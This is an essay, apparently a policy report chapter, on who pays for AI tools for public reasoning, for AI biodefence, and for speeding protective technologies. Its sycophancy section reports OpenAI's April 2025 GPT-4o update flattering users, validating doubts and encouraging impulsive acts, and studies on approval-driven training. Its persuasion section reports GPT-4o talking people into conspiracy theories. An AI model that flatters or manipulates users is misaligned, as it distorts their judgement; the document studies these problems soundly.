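The companies that build AI are a natural place to do AI safety research, but not to develop tools that help the public reason well. Researchers call many of these tools "AI for epistemics". They include systems that forecast events, check facts or trace claims to their sources. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* argues for working on them. This section also covers tools for deliberation and negotiation, because much of the benefit of both kinds of tools goes to people who don't buy them.

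| Tool | Who might buy it | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Traders, insurers, manufacturers | People who hear a warning in time |
| Fact-checking | Publishers, social media companies | Everyone who lives with the results of an election |
| Tracing claims to sources | Law firms, banks, researchers | Readers who would otherwise repeat an error |
| Deliberation | Governments, charities | Citizens who never took part |
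| Negotiation | Companies, lawyers, diplomats | People whom a failed deal would hurt |

Forecasts are the easiest to sell. A grain trader who learns a week early that a harvest will fail can profit only until rivals find out, so the trader keeps quiet. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, make some of this private knowledge public because anyone can read the odds. But they mostly cover questions that people enjoy betting on, and few people will bet on whether one county's hospitals will run out of beds in January. Trading volume on these markets doubled between May and July 2026, largely because of sport, according to a Pew Research Center report listed in *ForecastGym* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters.

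A better-informed public is a public good, and voters have little reason to pay for their own share of it. Suppose a ballot measure would waste $50 million in a city of a million people, or $50 per person, and one vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. Helping one voter recognize the waste is worth $500 to the city but only a twentieth of a cent to that voter.

Cheaper AI does not remove this problem, because an hour of reading is a far greater burden on the voter than the price of the software. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar limit in online deliberation. An AI can combine thousands of opinions quickly, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

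### Why pleasing answers can win

Buyers also have trouble telling good judgement from answers they like. If an adviser puts the chance of a recession at 30 percent and a recession follows, the adviser may have been wrong or just unlucky. A buyer would need to check many such forecasts to find out which, but can tell at once whether they like an answer.

A company that trains a model on customers' reactions may teach it to flatter them. During training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the score is a weighted average of accuracy and customer approval. An honest answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher as long as approval has a weight below 60 percent. If the company raises that weight from 55 to 65 percent,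 training starts to favour flattery, even if nobody intended it.

Something similar happened in April 2025 with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model's responses validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

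Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over bad behaviour even when users' reactions looked good.

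The quick withdrawal shows that very obvious flattery can hurt a company, but milder flattery may still be profitable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI for eight turns. The AI took some participants' side and disapproved of what others had done. Participants whose side it took rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher than the others did, and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They were also 25 percent more convinced that they were right, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

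That comparison may exaggerate the reward for flattery, since people may dislike disapproval more than they like praise. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version after finding that people often took neutral answers as agreement. The AI was also given only one side of each quarrel, so some of the people it supported may have been right.

A later experiment did include an ordinary assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. They tested whether it stuck to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly challenged it, and how often it accepted a user's assumptions without question.

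| Instructions to the model | Correct after repeated challenges | Accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Support the user and criticise gently | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Agree, even against the facts | 8.7% | 71.6% |

Two hundred people then used one version each to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The version without special instructions averaged 4.41 and 4.26, and the two flattering versions did no better. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the AI's advice, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

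Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people objected to the disagreement itself or to a colder manner. If manner was the problem, a company could make the accurate version friendlier and lose nothing. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that people rated answers higher as they went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, but lower when they became heavily flattering. So commercial pressure probably leads to mild flattery, which users are less likely to notice or complain about than heavy flattery.

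### An AI mediator

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner. Members then criticise the statement, and the system drafts and selects a revision in the same way.

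The original trial, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI mediator but not in groups without a mediator.

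A 56 percent preference is a small advantage, and the AI's speed may matter more to a public body. It wrote statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues cite American consultations on who should receive donated kidneys, which took 20 years to produce a widely praised formula. Faster drafting would have saved only part of that time, because patients and doctors still had to weigh the hard choices.

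*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two criticisms. Volpe argues that deliberation should not aim at consensus, and that Habermas never said it should. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, goals and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The second criticism matters for funding because a government that pays for the AI mediator may also choose the question and the voting rule. The voting rule can change the outcome, since some rules give minorities more weight than others.

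AI has been less impressive in live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups deciding how to divide money among charities gave an average satisfaction score of 4.5 both with and without an AI facilitator. This suggests that adding AI to a meeting is not enough to improve it, but it does not contradict the earlier trial, which tested an AI that drafted statements.

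### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People who believe a conspiracy theory are unlikely to buy a tool that argues against it, but researchers can pay them to try one. In a 2024 trial, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who each believed such a theory. Participants explained their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to it over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed something unrelated. Cheng and colleagues cite the trial as evidence of AI's persuasive power.

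Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A fact-checker who examined a sample of the AI's claims found nearly all of them true. Some of the same researchers later found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments probably mattered more than any special trust in machines.

Most participants still leaned toward their theory after the conversation. They had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a committed believer at home can end the chat. A health agency or social media company might pay for such conversations, but it would have to persuade people to start them.

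### Forecasting against skilled people

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI forecasters, or bots, with professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that Metaculus's ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to rule out luck, though the four best individual forecasters that summer were still human.

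An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

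A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically level with them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

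*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) points to another weakness, which is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasters are given the market's price. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. An AI could therefore look expert by copying the price, without adding anything to the market's forecast.

Copying a market's forecast is fine for a reader who only wants a good estimate, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market. Another open question in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Legislators need such forecasts to compare policies, but the forecasts are hard to check because only one of the policies will take effect.

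### Who funds the work now?

Forecasting has attracted private money. Alexander's earlier *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that some startups say they profit from using their systems to trade shares and bet on prediction markets. They could plausibly sell forecasts to other firms too, since Alexander says a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

Money for the civic tools is harder to trace. Google DeepMind paid for the Habermas Machine as research. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment approved by DeepMind's ethics committee, recruited 1,465 people to test whether reflecting with an AI before a group discussion improves the discussion. Companies publish such projects but rarely say what they cost. One exception is OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic ways to set rules for AI, which gave ten teams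 $100,000 each.

Governments may pay when a tool saves them work. British officials built a tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations, and in 2025 they estimated that it could save about £20 million a year in staff time. Those savings give them a reason to process opinions faster, though not necessarily to ask for more of them. Social media companies are less dependable buyers. Meta paid outside fact-checkers in the United States for years, then ended the arrangement in 2025.

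Charities have funded early projects. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks in 2025 building tools that help people reason and coordinate. Twenty fellows at the top rate would cost $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A small budget alone doesn't prove that this work is underfunded.

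### Do people need special tools?

Ordinary AI assistants may already do much of this work. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters, so a charity that spends a year building its own forecaster may find that general models have already caught up with it. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, written instructions alone raised accuracy under pressure from about 60 to 82 percent, and anyone can give a chatbot similar instructions for free.

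Few people will choose a setting that makes the assistant less pleasant, so a funder might do more good by testing popular assistants for flattery and publishing the results than by building another assistant. Schools, newspapers and public agencies could use the results to choose a supplier, which would give companies a reason to improve their scores. No single customer would pay for such tests, but they cost far less than training a model.

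Specialized tools still make sense where the maker of a general assistant has no reason to do the job well. Two countries that want a neutral mediator may not trust a model built in either country. A court that relies on AI to trace evidence needs a record of every step, which a casual user would find tedious.

### Persuasion in the wrong hands

An AI that can argue people out of a false belief may be able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), using theories that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it, and participants rated it more favourably when it argued for the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead, but a propagandist would not give it that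 instruction.

Labels offer little protection against sycophantic AI, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that flattering advice had about the same influence whether people thought it came from a human or an AI, although they trusted the AI less.

A mediation tool that predicts which wording each person will accept can help a group find common ground, but it could also help a political campaign make an unpopular policy sound agreeable. The campaign may well pay more for it than a citizens' group can. Tools that trace claims to their sources are harder to misuse this way, because a suspicious reader can check the source.

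## Who will pay for AI that defends against biological threats?

Biodefence means preventing, detecting and limiting disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. AI can help with this, but it may also make attacks more likely. In January 2026 Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin that he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic that year at 1 to 2 percent.

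Covid-19 cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP, which would be about $1.2 trillion today. At Moulange's odds, a loss of that size has an expected cost of $12 billion to $23 billion a year, not counting deaths. An extra $100 million a year for biodefence would pay for itself if it removed just under 1 percent of the risk. That seems achievable, but the odds are an expert's judgement about something that has never happened, and nobody has measured how much risk the money would remove.

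In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) divide defences against biological threats into layers that delay an attack, detect it, help people withstand it and combat the disease.

| Part of biodefence | What AI can do | Possible buyers | Why demand is weak or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders (delay) | Judge whether an unfamiliar sequence could be dangerous | Companies that make DNA | Rivals can skip the cost |
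| Finding outbreaks (detect) | Sort genetic data from sewage and patients | Health departments, hospitals | Places that don't pay also benefit |
| Protective equipment (withstand) | Predict shortages and plan stocks | Hospitals, employers, governments | Most of the stock sits unused in ordinary years |
| Drugs and vaccines (combat) | Design and improve candidates | Governments, insurers | The disease may never appear |

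AI helps least with equipment, since someone still has to make and store every mask. Scharfman and Strahle worry that physical defences will not get cheaper as fast as AI does.

### The cost of screening DNA orders

Biologists order custom-made DNA from specialist companies or make it themselves with benchtop machines. Careful suppliers use software to check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms, and their staff check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). AI can improve on a list of known dangers by estimating what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

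Suppose ten DNA suppliers each fill 100,000 orders a year and make a profit of $5 an order. Screening costs an average of $3 an order, mostly because staff must look into unclear cases. If all ten screen, they can all raise their prices by $3 and keep most of their customers, but if one doesn't, it can undercut the rest, because screened DNA works no better in an experiment than unscreened DNA. A supplier that screens without raising its prices gives up $300,000 of its $500,000 annual profit.

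One careless supplier can also undo much of the protection the others pay for. If nine suppliers turn a criminal away, he can try the tenth, whereas each pathogen station in the earlier example added some protection whatever the other cities did. Partial screening still deters people who can't tell which suppliers are careless. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with enough secrecy that criminals can't easily find the rest (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

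DNA suppliers that already screen orders have good reason to want a law requiring it. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says in its commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. They may also have a less admirable motive, because fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small rivals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the challenges for screening policy.

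### What the rules require

The United States requires nucleic acid synthesis screening only for research that receives federal money. A 2024 framework first set that condition, but in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

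Under the new policy, federally funded life scientists must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. NTI explains that these suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

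Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

In the example of the ten suppliers, this policy reserves some customers for the nine that screen. But the tenth can still sell to private laboratories at a lower price, and the policy does not cover machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article. He also warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, so the rule could fail for lack of money.

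Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. Moulange told Wiblin that, in his think tank's analysis, mandatory screening would be worth its cost to Britain even if no other country required it. If so, Britain doesn't need to wait for other countries, unlike a city deciding whether to pay for a pathogen station. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would make screening compulsory across the European Union if the European Parliament and the member states pass it.

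American screening rules may spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins points out that foreign suppliers have a reason to screen if they want access to American customers. Congress could strengthen that incentive by covering private buyers too. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells to US customers to screen, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

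### Who buys a warning?

Most sewage monitoring in the United States tests for particular viruses, such as those that cause Covid-19 and flu. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can detect viruses nobody was looking for. Each sample produces an enormous amount of data, nearly all of it from harmless microbes, and AI can help pick out the few sequences that scientists should examine. SecureBio, a non-profit, was running such a system at 31 sites in 19 American cities by late 2025.

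The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. An earlier warning would help even cities that had not paid for it, so national governments are the natural buyers. But a government has trouble judging whether what it buys is useful. BioWatch, a federal programme, has tested the air of large American cities for signs of an attack since the early 2000s. In more than 7 million tests it found 149 traces of the germs it tests for, all naturally occurring. Since no attack took place, nobody can tell from that record whether BioWatch would detect one.

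The value of an early warning also depends on the response to it. If a city learns of a new virus two weeks early but has no spare masks, tests or hospital beds, it gains much less than a city that can act immediately. A health department with $1 million may therefore sensibly hire nurses instead of paying for sequencing, even if sequencing is excellent value for a country that has already prepared its hospitals.

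### Masks for an epidemic that has not started

Suppose a hospital uses 100,000 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) in an ordinary year and wants another 900,000 in reserve. They cost $1 each and expire after five years, so it must replace 180,000 a year. Staff can use 100,000 of the oldest, but the hospital throws away the other 80,000. Software that predicts shortages and helps move ageing stock to busier hospitals could reduce this waste. But the hospital would still have to spend $900,000 to build the reserve, for an emergency that its current managers may never see.

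Governments neglect reserves too. The United States handed out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them before Covid-19. Manufacturers remember that Prestige Ameritech, a Texas company, expanded in 2009 to meet the demand and nearly went bankrupt when hospitals returned to cheaper imports. A company with that experience will want a long contract before it builds another production line.

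### Three companies and their customers

Investors have put about $70 million into three companies founded to defend against biological threats.

| Company | Money raised | Product | Stated customers or partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valthos | $30 million | Software that analyses biological threats and helps update medicines | Governments and life science companies |
| Red Queen Bio | $36 million | Antibody drugs against viruses | AI companies as partners; talks with governments about incentives |
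| Aclid | About $4 million | Automated screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers |

Valthos raised its money from the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund (Built In, *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems*, 2025). Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, used to run the life sciences division of Palantir, a software company with large government contracts (*OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding*, 2025). Valthos says its work strengthens biodefence today and prepares the way for "the adaptive, precision therapeutics of tomorrow" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*). If it succeeds with therapeutics, drug companies could become customers too.

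Red Queen Bio started with $15 million from a funding round that OpenAI led in November 2025. The company uses AI to design antibodies, makes and tests them in a laboratory, and feeds the results back into its models. Antibodies that bind more tightly to a virus should work at lower doses, so one factory could protect more people. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has now raised $36 million and will begin with bird flu and other influenza viruses, with human trials planned for 2027. Since a new drug usually costs at least $800 million to develop, Red Queen will need either far more capital or a large partner.

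Aclid, which sells software for screening DNA synthesis orders, raised $3.3 million in 2023, according to its announcement, *Startup creates security and compliance automation platform for gene and oligo synthesis* (2023). The software saves suppliers the labour of checking orders by hand and telephoning customers, which they had been doing before, according to *The Story of Aclid*. A supplier that already screens may therefore buy it just to cut costs, but one that doesn't screen has no such costs, so Aclid's market depends heavily on whether rules require screening. Aclid also competes with SecureDNA, a non-profit that offers screening for free.

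### Does the business depend on government?

Critics of these companies argue that only governments will buy much biodefence, and that they buy it mainly after a disaster. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, American biodefence spending rose from about $700 million that year to about $4 billion in 2002 and nearly $8 billion in 2005. On this view, the success of a company like Valthos depends on surviving until the next attack or pandemic and having a working product when government spending rises.

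Even that bet could fail, because governments tend to prepare for whatever has just happened. For about a decade, nearly half of the US national stockpile's budget went to anthrax vaccine. CGSR, a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" in White House interest in biosecurity over nearly 30 years (CGSR, 2026).

The 2026 budget seemed at first to confirm the critics' fears. The White House proposed cutting $361 million, or about 36 percent, from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies, along with $100 million from Project BioShield and about half the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The BARDA cut alone would have been five times the three companies' combined capital.

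Congress refused, slightly increasing the budgets of BARDA and Project BioShield and leaving the CDC's uncut. In its 2027 request the administration again asked for very large cuts to the health department, and by October it was clear that Congress would reject them again, according to Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*. But companies had to wait for the details because the Senate committee did not publish its health bill until mid-November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026).

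The government can suddenly change what it buys even when the total budget holds steady. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. He argued that these vaccines protect poorly against upper respiratory infections. Many vaccine scientists objected that the vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness from Covid-19, and that manufacturers can adapt them to a new virus unusually quickly. Companies that had planned around those projects lost their customer, even though Congress had not cut BARDA's budget.

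So the critics are right that government demand is unreliable, though the budget figures don't show that it will collapse. The figures do give new companies another reason to worry, because if BARDA's budget hardly grows, any new supplier has to win money that would have gone to an existing one. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* reports that the agencies want much more money for future emergencies. Agencies usually want more, so their request is only weak evidence of a shortfall.

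The argument fits Valthos best. Aclid needs the government to enforce a rule more than it needs the government to buy anything. Red Queen hopes to find private money. Its founders have looked to catastrophe insurance for ideas, and they reason that investors in AI cannot ignore the risk of another pandemic. But insurance and liability work poorly for unprecedented disasters, so a government might have to require such insurance before anyone bought much of it.

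### Products with an everyday use

Ordinary customers can pay for a protective product if it also solves a problem they have now. That makes Red Queen's choice of influenza promising. Flu puts many people in hospital every winter, and some of them respond poorly to vaccines. In November 2025 the drug company Merck agreed to pay about $9.2 billion for Cidara, which was testing a long-acting drug to prevent flu. That was 18 times the value of the mRNA projects that Kennedy cancelled. A company with a seasonal flu drug already has the factories and trial sites it would need if bird flu began to spread among people, but it has no similar commercial reason to prepare for smallpox.

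Broad vaccines could work the same way. Moulange told Wiblin that vaccines meant to cover whole families of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses, have reached the middle and late stages of human trials. If one replaced the yearly flu shot, health insurers would pay for protection against strains that don't exist yet.

Testing in hospitals can help detect new viruses. A doctor who cannot find the cause of a patient's brain infection may order metagenomic sequencing, and the patient's insurer may pay. The hospital then owns a machine and employs people who could also recognise a new virus. A health department would need to pay only for collecting the results and investigating the unusual ones. But hospitals test people who are already very ill, whereas testing sewage can reveal a virus while most infections are still mild.

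Clean indoor air may have the widest everyday use. An office with 100 workers might pay $5,000 a year for better filters. If the filters prevent a fifth of a sick day per worker and each sick day costs the employer $300, they save $6,000, so the employer should buy them even if it ignores the risk of a pandemic. A cinema has less reason to install the same filters, because the savings from fewer colds go to its customers and their employers, and few people will pay more for a ticket because of air they cannot see. A building code could require filters in both.

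Everyday demand also helps sustain mask production. Builders and painters buy respirators all year, and in March 2020 American regulators let hospitals use industrial models. Factories that serve builders can supply hospitals in an emergency, but builders' orders do not pay for the extra capacity an epidemic would need.

### Money from AI companies and foundations

AI companies have started to pay for biodefence, partly as investors. OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen and joined a $30 million one for Valthos. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to increase resilience and would consider similar investments (Seetharaman, 2025, *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was to receive shares in Red Queen because he had invested in its parent company, but OpenAI said he took no part in approving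 the deal.

Investment pays a biodefence company's bills for a few years, but investors eventually expect a return from sales, so the company still has to find customers. Gifts can fund work that has no customers, and in October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for a new non-profit AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for new threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic will each add up to £100 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

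The companies' share is computing, credits for using their models, and technical help. That should support a lot of analysis and design, but the lab cannot use it to hire nurses for a vaccine trial or buy sequencing machines. Those costs will have to come out of the government's £100 million, and the announcement did not include how many years that money must last.

Foundations can give cash. In 2017 the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust each promised $100 million to help start the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. The OpenAI Foundation, which has promised $25 billion for health and resilience to AI risks, could become a much larger donor. Cash donors would probably do the most good by paying for things that have no customers in normal times, such as sewage sequencing in poor countries and spare mask factories,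 and leaving flu drugs to companies like Merck.

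## Can protective technologies be made to arrive before the dangers they answer?

A flu drug that reaches patients a year after a pandemic starts will save far fewer people than one ready at the beginning. Funders of protective work therefore have to think about timing as well as how much they spend. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies, or slowing dangerous ones, to change the order in which they arrive.

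### From Bostrom to d/acc

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought governments probably couldn't stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies advance and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, protective gear and sensors and to delay biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to come early, because it could help with other dangers. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would consider superintelligence a protective technology.

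In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into a method for research funders and regulators. A funder assesses how each technology in a whole portfolio changes the risk from the others. The examples below follow a later chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*, by Sandberg, one of the team.

| Kind of technology | Effect on risk | Example |
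|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates or worsens a danger | Altering a virus so that it spreads more easily |
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself safer | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon |
| Defensive | Limits the harm and leaves the risky technology as it is | A vaccine against a whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

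Substitutes have a commercial advantage because anyone who needs electricity may buy solar panels, whether or not they care about the climate. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the method can be used only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the strategy a political aim in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his version "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He favours tools that protect people without giving a government or company more power over them, such as clean indoor air, open-source vaccines, secure phones and fact-checking notes approved by users across the political spectrum. A surveillance network run by one government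 would fail his test even if it stopped every attack. Bostrom, by contrast, had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. In a second essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin added ways to slow dangerous AI in case protective tools are not ready in time.

### Four ways to speed up an application

In the paper *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought's Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the strategy to uses of AI. They argue that AI improves so quickly that filling a market gap even slightly sooner could matter if it means a remedy arrives before the danger it addresses. Vaintrob said in a podcast interview that models often have an ability at least months before anyone turns it into a usable product. She and Cotton-Barratt propose four ways to shorten that delay.

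One way to make protective technologies arrive sooner is to supply data and tests. A company can train a forecasting model much more easily if it has dated records of events the model hasn't seen, such as developments in a small town that few people wrote about. A good test also gives developers a target, so someone who wants better negotiation tools might offer a prize for a way to measure how well they work.

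Developers can also add software around an existing model, or train it further for one task. Vaintrob cites a 2023 Epoch AI study that, as she recalls, found these methods could improve results as much as training the original model with 5 to 30 times more computing power. A small group can afford them even if it could never afford to train a leading model.

The third way to speed up protective work is to reserve some computing power for it. As AI takes over more research, the people who assign chips to projects will increasingly decide which fields advance. A funder could persuade AI companies or governments to commit to this in advance, although OpenAI's discontinued safety effort shows that voluntary promises may be unreliable.

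The remaining option is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI. An official may be unable to use a tool that sends confidential data to an outside company, however well it works. A more private version, a clearer interface or early training for staff could help that official more than a better model would.

The best way to speed up a protective technology depends on what is delaying it. Collecting more data won't help a hospital that already has a working tool and is waiting for its lawyers to approve it.

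### What a few months can change

Suppose that in month 24 criminals become able to use AI for a new kind of attack on hospitals. A model good enough to stop it appears in month 20, but developers then spend three months collecting data, two months building the software and two months getting hospitals to approve it. Hospitals start using the defense in month 27, three months after the attack becomes possible.

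A funder who collects the data before month 20 saves three months. Preparing the hospitals' approval process might save one more, which would bring the remedy into use in month 23, a month before the threat. A smaller effort that saves only two months would bring it into use in month 25, a month after the threat.

How much the smaller effort is worth depends on how the attack does harm. Suppose the attack becomes possible three months before the remedy would be in use. If it costs hospitals $1 billion a month until the remedy arrives, saving two months prevents $2 billion of damage and saving four prevents $3 billion, so the first two months are worth twice as much as the next two. But if one group will cause a single catastrophe as soon as it can, saving two months achieves nothing because the remedy still arrives too late, while saving four prevents the catastrophe.

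Now suppose that companies that would have worked on the remedy see the funder's project and move their staff to something else, offsetting half of the extra effort. The project then saves two months instead of four, and the remedy again arrives in month 25. To get it into use by month 23, the funder would have to pay for an effort that would save eight months if nobody else withdrew.

In practice, nobody knows when a threat will arrive. In the last column of the table, the threat is assumed to be equally likely to arrive in any month from 18 to 30, and the remedy is in time if it comes into use before the month the threat arrives.

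| Extra effort | Remedy in use | If the threat arrives in month 24 | Chance of being in time if the date is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 27 | 3 months late | 23% |
| Two months, half replaced | Month 26 | 2 months late | 31% |
| Two months | Month 25 | 1 month late | 38% |
| Four months, half replaced | Month 25 | 1 month late | 38% |
| Four months | Month 23 | 1 month early | 54% |

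When the date of the danger is uncertain, each month saved adds about 8 percentage points, so even the two-month effort has some value against a single catastrophe. A funder needs some reason to think that the danger and the remedy will arrive fairly close together, but doesn't need to know exactly when the danger will come. Saving four months will hardly matter if the remedy would otherwise be five years late.

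### Will the market or the next model cancel the effort?

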